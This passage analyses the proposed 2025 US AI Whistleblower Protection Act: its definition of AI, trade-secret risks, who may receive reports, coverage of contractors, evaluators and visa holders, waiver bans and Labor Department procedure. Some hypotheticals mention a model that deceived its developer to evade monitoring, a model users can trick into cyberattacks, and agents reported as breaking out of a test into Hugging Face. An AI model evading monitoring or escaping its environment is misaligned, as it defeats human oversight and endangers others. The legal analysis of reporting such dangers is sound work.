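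On balance, the sponsors should remove the phrase. If they want to give companies a chance to fix problems before the government hears of them, they could keep the requirement only for reports to outside bodies.

### What counts as artificial intelligence

The bill's definition of artificial intelligence includes five things:

- systems that perform tasks in unpredictable conditions without significant human oversight, or that learn from data
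- systems that solve tasks requiring human-like abilities such as perception, planning or communication
- systems designed to think or act like a human
- techniques, including machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task
- systems designed to act rationally, including software agents and robots

The list comes almost word for word from the defense act for fiscal year 2019, whose five definitions Stanford Law School quotes on its website. Every item except the one on techniques refers to an "artificial system," which the bill defines as software or a similar tool that uses machine learning "or other forms of artificial intelligence." The definitions are therefore circular, since each term is defined using the other.

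The circular definition seems to result from combining two older laws. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, quotes a nearly identical definition of "artificial intelligence system" from the Advancing American AI Act. That act covers the government's own use of AI, which explains why a bill about employers mentions an "agency business process."

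The circularity in the definitions should do little harm in practice, because both mention machine learning by name and the advanced models that worry the sponsors all use it. It is less clear whether the definitions cover software that only follows rules written by people. OMB tells agencies not to treat such software as AI, but its guidance would not bind a court interpreting the 2025 bill.

The bill's definition of an artificial system excludes a "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or a map navigation system. An employer might argue that this exception also covers a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. OMB's guidance on government purchasing, *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), supports the opposite reading. Its test is whether a product is widely available to the public and also has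 substantial purposes other than AI. Under that test, a word processor that corrects spelling would fall within the exception, but a product that people use mainly for its AI would not.

Under that test, the bill covers a chatbot but might not cover the driver-assistance software in an ordinary car, since people buy cars mostly to get around. A worker who reported a fault in that software could argue that machine learning techniques count as AI whatever product contains them. This is a fair argument, because the definition of an AI violation refers to artificial intelligence and doesn't mention artificial systems. But a court might hesitate to accept it, because the exception would then have very little effect outside the provision on security vulnerabilities.

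### Lawful acts and trade secrets

The bill protects a "lawful act" of providing information but does not explain what would make such an act unlawful. The most likely problem is trade secrets, which are information that has economic value because a company keeps it secret. Much of what an AI safety researcher knows would qualify, and a person who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or even criminal charges.

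Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, this immunity applies only if the person's sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The 2025 bill also protects people who report dangers and weak security when nobody has broken the law. If such a report contained trade secrets, the immunity might not apply, and the employer could argue that the disclosure was not a lawful act.

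A court could well reject this argument, because accepting it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. But a worker deciding whether to risk her career would have to consider it, and her safest course would be to describe the danger and leave out the technical details. That could make her report less convincing to the agency. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to all disclosures the bill protects.

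### Who may receive a report

A worker may report to any of the following:

- the Attorney General or "the appropriate regulatory official"
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress
- someone with supervisory authority over her
- a colleague whom she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or stop the misconduct, or to address it in some other way

A whistleblower may report to any of these recipients without going to her managers first. She also does not have to report outside the company, so the bill would have protected an employee like the one in *Digital Realty*, who had told only his own management.

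The United States has no general AI regulator, so it may be hard to say which official is "appropriate." This should make little difference to whether a worker is protected, because the entry for agencies has no such qualifier, so a report to the wrong agency would still count. It matters more for how the report is handled. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that any federal AI whistleblower law set up a hotline or designate an office to receive reports securely. Bullock and Arnold gave California similar advice, and warned that important information might otherwise go unused. The 2025 bill does neither, so a worker's report could be protected even if no one in government is responsible for reading it.

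It is also unclear whether state agencies count. Gitau and colleagues want to add state regulators and attorneys general to the list, and Luskin reads the bill as covering reports to federal agencies. But the entry for agencies omits the word "federal," which the sponsors used when they defined violations of law, so a state attorney general's office may already qualify. Naming state agencies explicitly would still be useful, since a whistleblower should not have to go to court to find out.

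The list does not include the press, the general public, watchdog groups or outside researchers. The bill would therefore not protect a worker who was unsure of her facts and showed a puzzling test result to a university expert before deciding whether to report it. The bill also does not mention the worker's own lawyer, although the trade secret immunity does. It is unclear whether the bill covers reports to company directors. The Right to Warn signatories had asked for a way to reach the board, but an outside director may be neither the worker's supervisor nor somebody "working for the employer."

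Section 3(a) also protects people who start, testify in or assist an investigation by Congress or an appropriate agency, or a related legal action. Gitau and colleagues identify two gaps, both of which Congress has closed for federal employees. The bill does not explicitly protect someone who helps a colleague prepare a report, and it does not protect someone who refuses an unlawful order. An engineer who refused to delete test results that her company was legally required to keep would have to report the order to be protected.

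### Going public as a last resort

Gitau and colleagues object that a worker whose official reports lead nowhere must either give up or go public and lose all protection. They would protect a public disclosure in any one of three situations:

- she has already reported internally or externally, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time
- she reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health
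- she reasonably believes that reporting through the usual channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence

Disclosures of classified information would not qualify. Gitau and colleagues describe protection for going directly to the public as unprecedented in the United States, though other countries offer it when a risk is imminent. This claim seems too strong, at least for government workers. *Whistleblower Protection Laws*, a summary by the U.S. Trade and Development Agency, gives a rule for federal employees that does not restrict who may receive most disclosures. The exceptions are information that the law specifically prohibits employees from disclosing or that an executive order requires them to keep secret.

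AI companies have more reason than most employers to fear public disclosure. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let companies obtain their competitors' secrets by hiring away staff. Such a law could also endanger the public, because details of a dangerous capability, such as a method for making a pathogen, might help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it and could not be withdrawn once published.

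The proposal also does not limit going public to a last resort. Only one of the three situations requires the worker to report to anyone first. A worker who reasonably expected retaliation could go straight to a journalist, and that expectation will often be reasonable, since the bill exists because companies retaliate. The proposal excludes technical details that would help someone misuse a model only if they are classified.

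Still, the gap is a problem, especially while no agency has a duty to act on AI warnings. A narrower rule could require workers to report to the government first, except in an emergency, and protect only a general description of the danger. This would give workers another option if an agency ignored them, without protecting the release of a model's most sensitive details. Even this rule would go beyond the sponsors' stated aim, since Grassley has said the bill is not meant to end companies' right to confidentiality.

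### Four disclosures under the bill

The easiest case is a security engineer who discovers that most of her company's staff can copy the weights of its newest model. Because the lapse makes theft possible, it is an AI security vulnerability even if nothing has been stolen, and she can report it to her supervisor, the FBI or a member of Congress. Her main risk lies in how she gathers evidence. If she copies the weights to her own laptop to prove that it is possible, the company may accuse her of stealing a trade secret, and a court may find that the copying was not a lawful act. It is safer for her to describe the access controls without copying the weights.

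Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical example of the second case, a concealed test result. A company's internal tests show that users can trick its new model into carrying out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to get around, releases the model and misrepresents the results in public. Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal.

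An employee who reported the test results to an agency would have a good claim under the 2025 bill. She could identify the model, the test and the likely harm, and the weak safeguards would count as a failure to respond. California's SB 53 might not help her much. The expected damage is well below $1 billion, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out cyberattacks that a human directs. The company's false statements might therefore fall outside SB 53's ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk. If she gave the results to a reporter instead, the federal bill would not protect her, even though the company had lied to the public.

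Suppose a developer breaks state law by failing to notify California of a critical safety incident within the 15 days that SB 53 allows. The incident involved a model that deceived the developer to evade monitoring, in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. State law already protects an employee in California who reports the missed deadline, but not a contractor. A contractor would need the federal bill, which does not cover the missed deadline as such. He would have to argue that the model still poses a substantial and specific danger, and that hiding the incident from the state was an inappropriate response to that danger. He could not make this argument if the developer had only left a required item out of a published transparency report.

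For the last case, suppose, as Sayidali and colleagues do, that an employee had warned a government agency before OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, so she could not have named it. But she might have known that the barrier around the test was weak, that the agents were good at finding software flaws, and when the evaluation would begin. Together these facts could make the danger specific, while a general fear that capable agents might escape some day would not.

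She would also have to show that the danger was substantial. A break-in at one private company is not obviously a threat to public safety or national security, so her report would be stronger if it explained what else the agents could reach once they were out. If her managers had dismissed her concern, she could cite that as the failure to respond. If they had added monitoring and told her it was enough, she would have to explain why she reasonably disagreed.

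The bill's other provisions would probably not have helped her. She was concerned that the agents would get out, not that somebody would steal them, and nobody had yet broken a federal law when she gave her warning. After the break-in, she could have reported an event that may have involved a federal computer crime, and her claim would have been easier to establish, but it would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

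## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act: people covered and the ban on waivers

An OpenAI employee who warned an agency before the Hugging Face break-in would at least have been among the people the 2025 bill covers. A researcher who tested the same agents for an outside organization might have known as much but had no claim against OpenAI. The difference comes from the bill's definitions of "covered individual" and "employer," which have to be read together.

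### Protection follows the paycheck

A covered individual is a current or former employee or independent contractor. An employer is any person or organization engaged in commerce that "pays any compensation to a covered individual" in exchange for work. The Senate text forbids employers to retaliate against covered individuals, so a worker can usually bring a claim only against the company that pays her.

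This test is broad in some ways. A small fee is enough, and the company need not be an AI developer, sell shares to the public or hold a federal contract. A researcher on the payroll of a developer's private subsidiary has a claim against the subsidiary, which avoids the dispute over subsidiaries that defeated many early Sarbanes-Oxley cases. But someone who probes a model without pay has no employer under the bill. A worker probably also has no claim against the manager who fired her, because the definition of an employer covers officers and employees only if they pay the worker, and managers rarely pay workers with their own money.

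The table applies the test to six people who might learn something alarming about the same developer's model.

| Person | Who pays her | Whom she could bring a claim against |
|---|---|---|
| Staff researcher | The developer | The developer |
| Former employee | The developer, until she left | The developer, including for reprisals after she left |
| Freelance tester | The developer | The developer |
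| Data worker at a subcontractor | The subcontractor | The subcontractor, but probably not the developer |
| Evaluator testing the model under an unpaid agreement | Her own organization | Her organization, but probably not the developer |
| Staff member on an employer-sponsored visa | The developer | The developer, though winning would not secure her right to stay in the country |

The staff researcher is clearly covered, and the freelance tester is nearly as well protected. The developer may not end the tester's contract or cut her rate because she reported a danger. Her protection is weaker after the contract ends, because the bill forbids discrimination in an employee's "post-employment" but for contractors mentions only the terms of the work they provide. A developer that stopped offering her work could argue that those terms no longer existed. She could answer that the bill separately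 forbids blacklisting, and that Congress would have had no reason to include former contractors if nothing protected them. If a staffing agency pays her, the agency is her employer, and she has the same problem as the data worker.

### Retaliation after the job ends

Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the False Claims Act, which protects people who expose fraud against the government, covers retaliation that happens after they leave their jobs. Debbi Potts, a campus director at a Denver college, resigned when she learned it was violating accreditation standards. The college sued her for breaking an agreement not to discuss the violations, and she sued it for retaliation, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court dismisses whistleblower’s anti-retaliation lawsuit* (2018). She lost because the court held that the act does not protect people from retaliation once they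 are no longer employees.

David Felten alleged that a Michigan hospital fired him for reporting unlawful conduct and then kept him from finding a comparable job by disparaging him to nearly 40 institutions. According to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, the trial court dismissed his disparagement claim. The appeals court reversed this in 2021 and held that an "employee" includes a former one. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *William Beaumont Hospital v. United States, ex rel. Felten*, so the disagreement remains.

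The 2025 bill avoids this dispute by expressly covering former employees and forbidding discrimination in the terms of "post-employment," which it does not define. The clearest examples are financial, such as canceling vested shares, withholding severance pay or excluding someone from a sale of employee stock. A campaign like the one Felten described would probably count as blacklisting. A lawsuit like the one against Potts is harder to classify. A former employee could argue that her exit agreement sets the terms of her post-employment and that the company is using it to punish her, or that the suit is a form of harassment. The company would reply that it is only enforcing a contract. The sponsors would do well to mention retaliatory suits explicitly, because a lawsuit can ruin someone financially even if she wins.

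The bill also seems to leave out prospective employers. It bars a developer from telling competitors to avoid a former researcher, but it may not stop a competitor that has never paid her from rejecting her because she testified to Congress. The list of forbidden reprisals also omits refusing to hire. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a researcher could lose her career in the field even if her old employer obeyed the law.

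### Workers whom another company pays

AI developers often use outside firms to supply data workers, who label training material or rate a model's answers. Suppose a data worker at one of these firms tells a member of Congress that a developer's model is dangerous. Her employer could not fire her for this under the bill, which does not require the danger to come from the worker's own employer. She would still have a claim against her employer if the developer had asked for her dismissal. But her employer may have little money, and it cannot return her to a project that the developer controls.

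She might also bring a claim against the developer, but it would probably fail, though she would have a reasonable argument. The developer is an employer because it pays its own staff, and she is a covered individual because the subcontractor employs her. The bill forbids an employer to retaliate "directly or indirectly" against "a covered individual," without adding that the person must be its own worker. But the bill's definition of an employer links payment to work done for the company that pays, and the Supreme Court read similar words in Sarbanes-Oxley as referring to a company's own employees.

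Congress used broader wording in *116th Congress Public Law 257*, which protects people who report criminal antitrust violations. It defines a covered individual as an "employee, contractor, subcontractor, or agent of an employer." That definition would cover a self-employed subcontractor, though perhaps not a subcontracting company's employees. Data workers abroad have the further problem that courts presume a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the 2025 bill contains no such indication.

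The evaluator is in much the same position as the data worker but is likely to know more. Gitau and colleagues describe researchers at independent organizations that test advanced models before release, often through an unpaid partnership with the developer. A researcher might discover that the developer had published only the favorable results, designed a test to understate the model's abilities, or misrepresented the findings to a regulator. Her own organization may not punish her for reporting this, but the developer could refuse to let her test its models again.

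Whether the developer pays for the evaluation has limited importance, because the money would go to the organization, which would still pay the researcher. The bill also does not clearly protect the organization itself. A developer could respond to one researcher's report by ending the whole partnership, which gives the organization a reason to discourage its staff from reporting.

The rules on internal reports make this worse, because a report counts only if the recipient works for the whistleblower's own employer. An outside evaluator who takes an alarming result to the developer's safety team has told the people best placed to fix it, but she has not made a protected disclosure. If the developer complained and her organization then dismissed her, she might have no claim against either. She would be safer reporting to her own supervisor or to the government first.

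### Covering people with access under a written agreement

Gitau and colleagues would replace "covered individual" with "covered person" and add anyone an employer has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They would also expand "employer" to include any entity that can influence the person's work for the developer through a written contract, whether or not it pays that person. Both changes are necessary because, under the first alone, the evaluator would be a covered person but might still have no claim against the developer. The second would also help with internal reports, because the developer would become one of her employers.

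One precedent is the Supreme Court's decision in *Lawson v. FMR LLC*. The case concerned mutual funds, public companies that usually have no employees of their own because outside firms manage them. *S. Ct.: SOX whistleblower provision extends to public company's private contractors* (Hamilton and Waltemath, 2014) reports that one plaintiff had worked for FMR, a private management company, for 14 years. She said the company had in effect forced her out after she warned that its accounting methods overstated the funds' expenses. The other plaintiff said he lost his job after pointing out errors in a draft SEC filing.

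The Supreme Court held 6–3 that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a public company's private contractors and subcontractors, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lawson v. FMR LLC*. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that without this protection, the law would miss nearly everyone who could expose fraud in a mutual fund. She noted that Enron's outside contractors had kept quiet mainly for fear of retaliation. Like these workers, evaluators see inside a company that does not employ them.

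The second precedent is 41 U.S.C. § 4712, the federal contractor law, which another pending bill would amend. Its current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees, who do not work for the government directly. Gitau and colleagues conclude that protection for people who inspect someone else's work should depend on the work they do rather than on who formally employs them.

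But neither precedent goes as far as their proposal. In *Lawson*, the workers had a claim against the contractor that employed them, not against the mutual funds. The 2025 bill already gives an evaluator an equivalent claim against her own organization, but not against the developer whose model she tests.

In December 2025, a federal judge in Washington considered a similar problem under § 4712 in *Angeline v. ATCS, PLLC* (available on FindLaw). Barry Angeline taught management methods to federal disaster staff in Puerto Rico. His employer was a subcontractor two levels below ATCS, which the government had hired. After he reported mismanagement to congressional offices and an inspector general, an ATCS manager told him he was off the project. ATCS maintained that the government had ended the project because of poor work.

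The judge rejected Angeline's argument that a contractor's employee may sue any other contractor. But he refused to rule for ATCS, because § 4712 might cover a company higher in the chain if its action was the "functional equivalent" of a dismissal, a question he left open. An evaluator or data worker would have more trouble making the "functional equivalent" argument under the 2025 bill, because the bill bans reprisals only by employers and defines employers by whom they pay. The judge had relied partly on the absence of any limit in § 4712 on who can commit a reprisal.

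The case for the proposal therefore rests more on its merits than on precedent, and the merits are good. Developers use outside evaluations to reassure governments and the public, and those evaluations are less convincing if an evaluator risks losing her access by reporting what she saw. But the wording is too broad. Many business customers get early access to unreleased models under written agreements, and even large corporations could qualify as "persons". A corporation that lost its access after complaining about a model might then claim the remedies of a dismissed worker.

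Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised a similar worry for the dissenters in *Lawson*, writing that the majority had given Sarbanes-Oxley "a stunning reach" and using babysitters as an example. The majority answered that the Labor Department had protected contractors' employees for almost a decade without the flood of irrelevant claims that FMR predicted. That record is only partly reassuring about the 2025 bill, which covers any federal violation connected with AI, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley mainly concerns fraud.

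The Court also mentioned possible limits on who counts as a contractor. One, according to Morgan Lewis' *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies’ Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014), was that the work should last for "a significant period of time." Congress should not borrow that limit for AI, because a test before a model's release may be short. It could instead cover individuals who test, audit or supply labor for a developer's systems under a written agreement. It could also let a court restore their access to those systems, since reinstatement and back pay would do little for an evaluator who still has her job and salary.

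### Workers on sponsored visas

Many employees of leading AI companies hold temporary visas, most commonly the H-1B, and can stay in the United States only while an employer sponsors them. Gitau and colleagues point out that if these workers blow the whistle, they risk their homes and their progress toward permanent residency as well as their jobs. The 2025 bill covers them like any other employees but does not mention immigration.

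If a company withdrew a worker's visa sponsorship because of a report she made, she could probably show that it had discriminated in the terms of her employment. Timing is the greater difficulty, because the bill lets her move her claim to court if the Labor Department has not decided it within 180 days, and she may have to leave the country well before then. An order to reinstate her is of little use if she no longer has permission to work.

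The proposal would treat withdrawing or failing to renew a worker's visa petition as retaliation if the employer did so in response to a protected report. The worker would have to make a "credible showing" to the Department of Homeland Security, with documents, that retaliation had ended or endangered her legal status. If she did, the department would have to let her work and suspend any deportation for up to two years, even if she had not yet won her case. It could extend this relief while her complaint was pending.

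Gitau and colleagues take this structure from the POWER Act, which they describe as direct precedent. However, that act is only a proposal, so it provides wording but no experience of how the system would work. An employee who expected to lose her job for ordinary reasons might also file a weak complaint to stay in the country longer. Requiring documentary evidence reduces this risk but does not remove it.

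The larger obstacle may be political, because the bill could lose some Republican support if it included immigration relief. A more modest amendment would add actions against a worker's immigration status to the list of forbidden reprisals and leave deportation out. That would make clear that a company may not threaten to withdraw a visa petition, but it would not help someone whose status had already lapsed.

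### What the waiver ban covers

Under Section 3(c) of the bill, the "rights and remedies" in the section may not be "waived or altered," even by a contract the worker has signed. A company therefore cannot make covered workers give up the right to report a danger, and it cannot cap the damages they may recover.

The word "altered" makes the 2025 bill's ban broader than that of Section 4712, which covers only waivers. Under Section 4712, a company might argue that a worker who must notify her manager before contacting an agency has kept her right to report. The 2025 bill would void that notice requirement for adding a condition that Congress did not impose. It would also void a clause that gave her only three months to file a claim.

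The ban applies to "any contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment," with matching words for independent contractors, so it would cover an offer letter, a severance agreement and a freelance contract. Section 4712 has a comma between "policy" and "form," which makes it clear that an ordinary company policy counts. The bill's missing comma should not matter much, since a rule that staff must follow to keep their jobs is a condition of employment anyway. The bill does not specify whether the ban covers contracts signed before enactment, although "any" suggests that it does.

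A literal reading of the ban would void even a settlement in which a worker dropped her claim in exchange for money. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this, because the aviation procedure that the bill borrows allows settlements with the Labor Department's agreement. It is less clear whether a severance contract that releases all claims before anyone has filed a complaint counts as a waiver, and courts would have to decide.

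Many employment contracts send disputes to an arbitrator, whom the parties pay to decide the case in private and without a jury. The bill voids any agreement that requires arbitration, mediation or a similar process "prior to seeking relief." Even if that wording does not cover clauses that require arbitration *instead of* a complaint to the Labor Department, the ban on altering remedies should void them, because they would take away the complaint and the jury trial that the bill provides. The worker may still choose arbitration after a dispute arises.

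### Four clauses in a researcher's contract

Suppose a researcher's contract contains a nondisclosure clause, a non-disparagement clause, a term that cancels her vested shares if she breaks either, and an arbitration clause. She leaves and tells a Senate committee that the company's newest model can help people make a biological weapon and that managers ignored the test results.

A nondisclosure clause would remain in an employee's contract, but the company could not use it to justify punishing her for a protected report. Fisher Phillips summarizes the bill as overriding nondisclosure agreements, although the text never mentions them. The bill has this effect indirectly, by giving her a right not to suffer retaliation that no contract can take away. The company might also argue that breaking the contract made her report unlawful, since the bill protects only a "lawful act." A court should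 reject this argument, because otherwise any company could remove the protection by adding a confidentiality clause. The protection is weaker against a lawsuit for breach of contract, which the waiver ban would clearly block only if the suit itself counted as retaliation.

The non-disparagement clause would also be unenforceable against her statement to the committee, however harshly she criticized the company's managers. It would still apply if she repeated the same words on a podcast.

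If the company canceled her shares because of the report, she could bring a claim for retaliation, and the company could not use the forfeiture term as a defense. She would have a weaker case if, like Daniel Kokotajlo, she had put her shares at risk by refusing to sign an exit agreement and had not yet reported anything. The bill also would not stop a company from canceling shares for an unrelated reason, such as joining a competitor, if the contract and other law allowed it.

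A whistleblower could ignore an arbitration clause and take her complaint to the Labor Department. But the bill lifts the arbitration requirement only for claims under its own provisions. If she also sought an unpaid bonus unrelated to her report, she might have to arbitrate that claim separately. The company could also take its own claims against her to arbitration.

### Void clauses that still keep people quiet

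The waiver ban helps employees who know about it, but a researcher who has never read the bill sees only a contract that forbids her to disclose anything and puts her shares at risk. Gitau and colleagues object that the ban takes effect only after a whistleblower has come forward, while a larger group stays silent because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that their contracts bind them. Even an employee who suspects that a clause is void may not want to challenge a wealthy company over it. The employer has little reason to remove the clause, since the bill sets no penalty for including it.

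Requiring employers to tell workers about their rights would be a simple way to solve part of this problem. U.S. Code § 4712 requires federal agencies to ensure that contractors tell employees about their whistleblower rights in writing, in the workforce's main language. The 2025 bill has no such requirement. A written notice would not reassure everyone, but it would reach people who would otherwise never hear of the law.

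Gitau and colleagues want to go further and make it illegal to impede or discourage any protected report. Their draft would cover companies that impose or merely keep an agreement that people could reasonably understand to restrict such reports. It is modeled on SEC Rule 21F-17, which took effect in 2011 and which OpenAI's anonymous whistleblowers invoked in 2024. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Sweeps Up More Companies Over Whistleblower-Impeding Language* (2023) explains that even a threat to enforce a confidentiality agreement can violate the rule. The SEC does not need to find an employee whom the agreement silenced.

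The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in September 2023 to settle charges under this rule, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2023), the firm had required new employees to promise not to give confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for the agency. It also withheld deferred pay, sometimes worth millions of dollars, from about 400 departing employees until they affirmed that they had not complained to any government body.

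In 2017 the firm emailed its whole staff that they were free to speak to regulators. But according to the SEC order, it did not correct its employment agreements until 2019 or its exit releases until July 2023, after the investigation had begun. The SEC acted against the firm despite the email, which suggests how the agency might answer the question that Senator Warren and Representative Trahan put to OpenAI about a generous handbook and a strict contract.

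The 2025 bill's waiver ban could also miss a statement in the exit releases, in which the employee affirms that she has filed no complaint. This statement describes the past and gives up no right, so the ban might not void it. Yet an employee who had reported the firm would have to lie, reveal herself or lose her money. If the firm then withheld her pay, she could bring a retaliation claim under the bill, but she would first have to give up her anonymity. A rule like the SEC's prohibits the release itself.

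D.E. Shaw's $10 million penalty was over twenty times the previous record under Rule 21F-17(a), according to *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement* on NYU Law's Compliance and Enforcement blog. Earlier that month, the energy company Monolith Resources had paid only $225,000, which would mean very little to a leading AI developer. *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* (2023), by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the OpenAI whistleblowers, identifies Monolith as the first privately held company outside the investment business to face such charges.

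Copying the rule into the 2025 bill would not be enough. The SEC can examine contracts and fine companies even if no employee sues. The bill relies on workers to file complaints, which people frightened into silence by a contract are unlikely to do. Gitau and colleagues separately propose letting the Labor Department impose civil penalties, and this proposal should be combined with the rule. Congress would also need to let the department open an investigation without a complaint.

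A ban on "discouraging" reports would be vague and would put every broad confidentiality agreement at risk, but employers could solve most of the problem by adding a sentence exempting reports protected by the act. Fisher Phillips already advises employers that their nondisclosure templates may need changes under the current bill. The sponsors should adopt the ban because it would protect people before they risked anything.

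### What companies may still keep secret

The waiver ban protects only the rights that the bill creates, so confidentiality agreements would still bind an employee who spoke to the press. An engineer could tell the FBI that a model's weights are badly secured but still face a lawsuit for telling a newspaper the same thing.

A company could also still bring trade-secret claims over disclosures that the bill does not protect. If the engineer gave the newspaper the model's source code, the company could sue her for that even though her report to the FBI was lawful.

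Evaluators face another difficulty when the developer's confidentiality agreement is with their organization. An evaluator's employer could not use that agreement to justify firing her for reporting to a regulator. But the developer might still sue the organization for breach of contract, and the organization is probably not a covered individual whose rights the ban protects. A small nonprofit that could not afford such a lawsuit would have good reason to ask its researchers to stay silent, even if it could not force them to.

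## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act: from a Labor Department complaint to federal court

A worker who made a protected report about a covered employer can still lose if she files too late or in the wrong place. Under the 2025 bill, she must complain to the Labor Department before going to court, following a procedure that Congress wrote for airline workers. She may take the claim to a federal court if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days.

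A hypothetical safety researcher earns $300,000 a year in salary and $400,000 in equity. She tells her supervisor that the company is ignoring a specific danger in its newest model. The company fires her on 3 March 2027, when the bill is in force.

### Ninety days to complain

The bill sets no deadline for the Labor Department complaint, but it applies the "rules and procedures" of 49 U.S.C. § 42121(b), part of a 2000 aviation law known as AIR21. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints for the department. The statute, in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, gives a worker 90 days from the violation to file. The department's rules for aviation cases, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for the Handling of Discrimination Complaints Under Section 519* (2003), start that period once the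 employer has made its decision and told the worker. The researcher would therefore have until 1 June 2027 to file.

Her lawyer could argue that "rules and procedures" do not include a filing deadline, but the argument is weak. The 90-day limit is in § 42121(b)(1), and the bill expressly changes another part of that paragraph, on who receives notice of the complaint. The sponsors evidently considered the paragraph and did not change the deadline. The department also applies a 90-day limit under the Anti-Money Laundering Act, according to OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024). Like the 2025 bill, that act has a 180-day route to court and double back pay.

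Ninety days is a short time for someone who has just lost her job and may still be negotiating severance. Sarbanes-Oxley and the criminal antitrust law both allow 180 days. The bill also makes the deadline easy to miss because it states only the time limits for lawsuits, which run for years. Gitau and colleagues list only the longer limits in their summary of the bill. A worker who relied on them could wait a year and find that she had no claim to take to court. The Federal Aviation Administration tells airline workers in *What is the AIR21 Whistleblower Protection Program?* that they may still file after 90 days, but the Labor Department may reject a late complaint. Congress should write a deadline of at least 180 days into the bill.

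### Investigation and reinstatement

Suppose the researcher files on 1 April. Her complaint must be in writing and should describe what happened and when, but it needs no particular form. The department then informs the company of her allegations and the evidence for them. In an aviation case, it also notifies the FAA. But the 2025 bill requires notice only to those named in the complaint, including the employer, so no agency with AI expertise would automatically learn of her warning.

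The company has 20 days to respond. The department will not investigate unless the complaint, together with any interview of the researcher, indicates four things:

- she made a protected report
- the company knew or suspected that she had made it
- the company treated her worse
- the circumstances suggest that the report contributed to that treatment

A dismissal shortly after the report is normally enough to establish the last point. The company can still prevent an investigation by showing at this stage, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway.

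If the case goes ahead, investigators have 60 days from the filing, in this example until 31 May, to decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. If there is, they issue a preliminary order, and the part requiring the company to take her back applies immediately, even if the company objects. This feature of AIR21 is valuable because the researcher could return to her salary and probably resume vesting her shares while the dispute continued.

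Preliminary reinstatement may be less valuable at an AI company than at an airline. Under the aviation rules, it is not appropriate if the employer establishes that the worker is a security risk. An AI developer could call a researcher a security risk for copying confidential test results to support her report, particularly if her job gave her access to unreleased models. The Labor Department would probably write separate rules for the AI law, and it should make clear that a protected report does not by itself make someone a security risk.

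A company may also dispute whether a court can enforce the preliminary order. AIR21 provides for lawsuits to enforce final orders and does not mention preliminary ones. The department's rules allow lawsuits to enforce both, but the company could argue that the rules go further than the statute.

Either side has 30 days to object to the investigators' findings and request a hearing. An administrative law judge at the department then hears the case afresh, without the formal rules of evidence. The losing side may appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board, whose decision the Secretary of Labor can review, and then to a federal court of appeals, according to an OSHA fact sheet for aviation workers.

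If nobody objects to the findings within 30 days, they become the department's final decision and no court can review them. Suppose investigators reject the researcher's complaint and she does not object, expecting to sue once 180 days have passed. She would also lose her right to sue, because the bill allows a lawsuit only if the department has not made a final decision in that time.

### What each side has to prove

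Under AIR21, the worker must show that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. If she does, the employer can still win by proving with clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard than showing that something is more likely than not.

The Supreme Court interpreted this test in *Murray v. UBS Securities*. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and federal rules required him to work independently of its traders. According to the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), a later appeals court ruling in the case, he told a supervisor in December 2011 and January 2012 that two traders were asking him for reports supporting their business strategies. UBS fired him about a month after his second complaint. He sued under Sarbanes-Oxley,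 which uses AIR21's burdens of proof, and won $903,300 at trial. The appeals court vacated the judgment in 2022 because the trial judge had not told jurors that UBS must have acted with retaliatory intent.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision 9–0 in February 2024. It held that a whistleblower must prove that the report was a contributing factor but need not prove retaliatory intent, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. The Court understood retaliatory intent to mean something like prejudice or animus. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a concurrence that a worker must still show intent to discriminate, meaning the employer treated her differently because of the report. The researcher could therefore win even if her manager bore her no ill will and simply thought that someone who reports dangers would slow the next launch.

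Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024) notes that about a dozen other federal whistleblower statutes use the same standard. The 2025 bill would also use it, since it borrows the same section of AIR21.

The ruling left open how much a report must contribute to a firing. In February 2025 the appeals court vacated Murray's award again, with one judge dissenting. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The majority held that the report must actually have helped cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that consults its lawyers before firing a whistleblower. The report affected how the company handled the dismissal but may not have been a reason for it.

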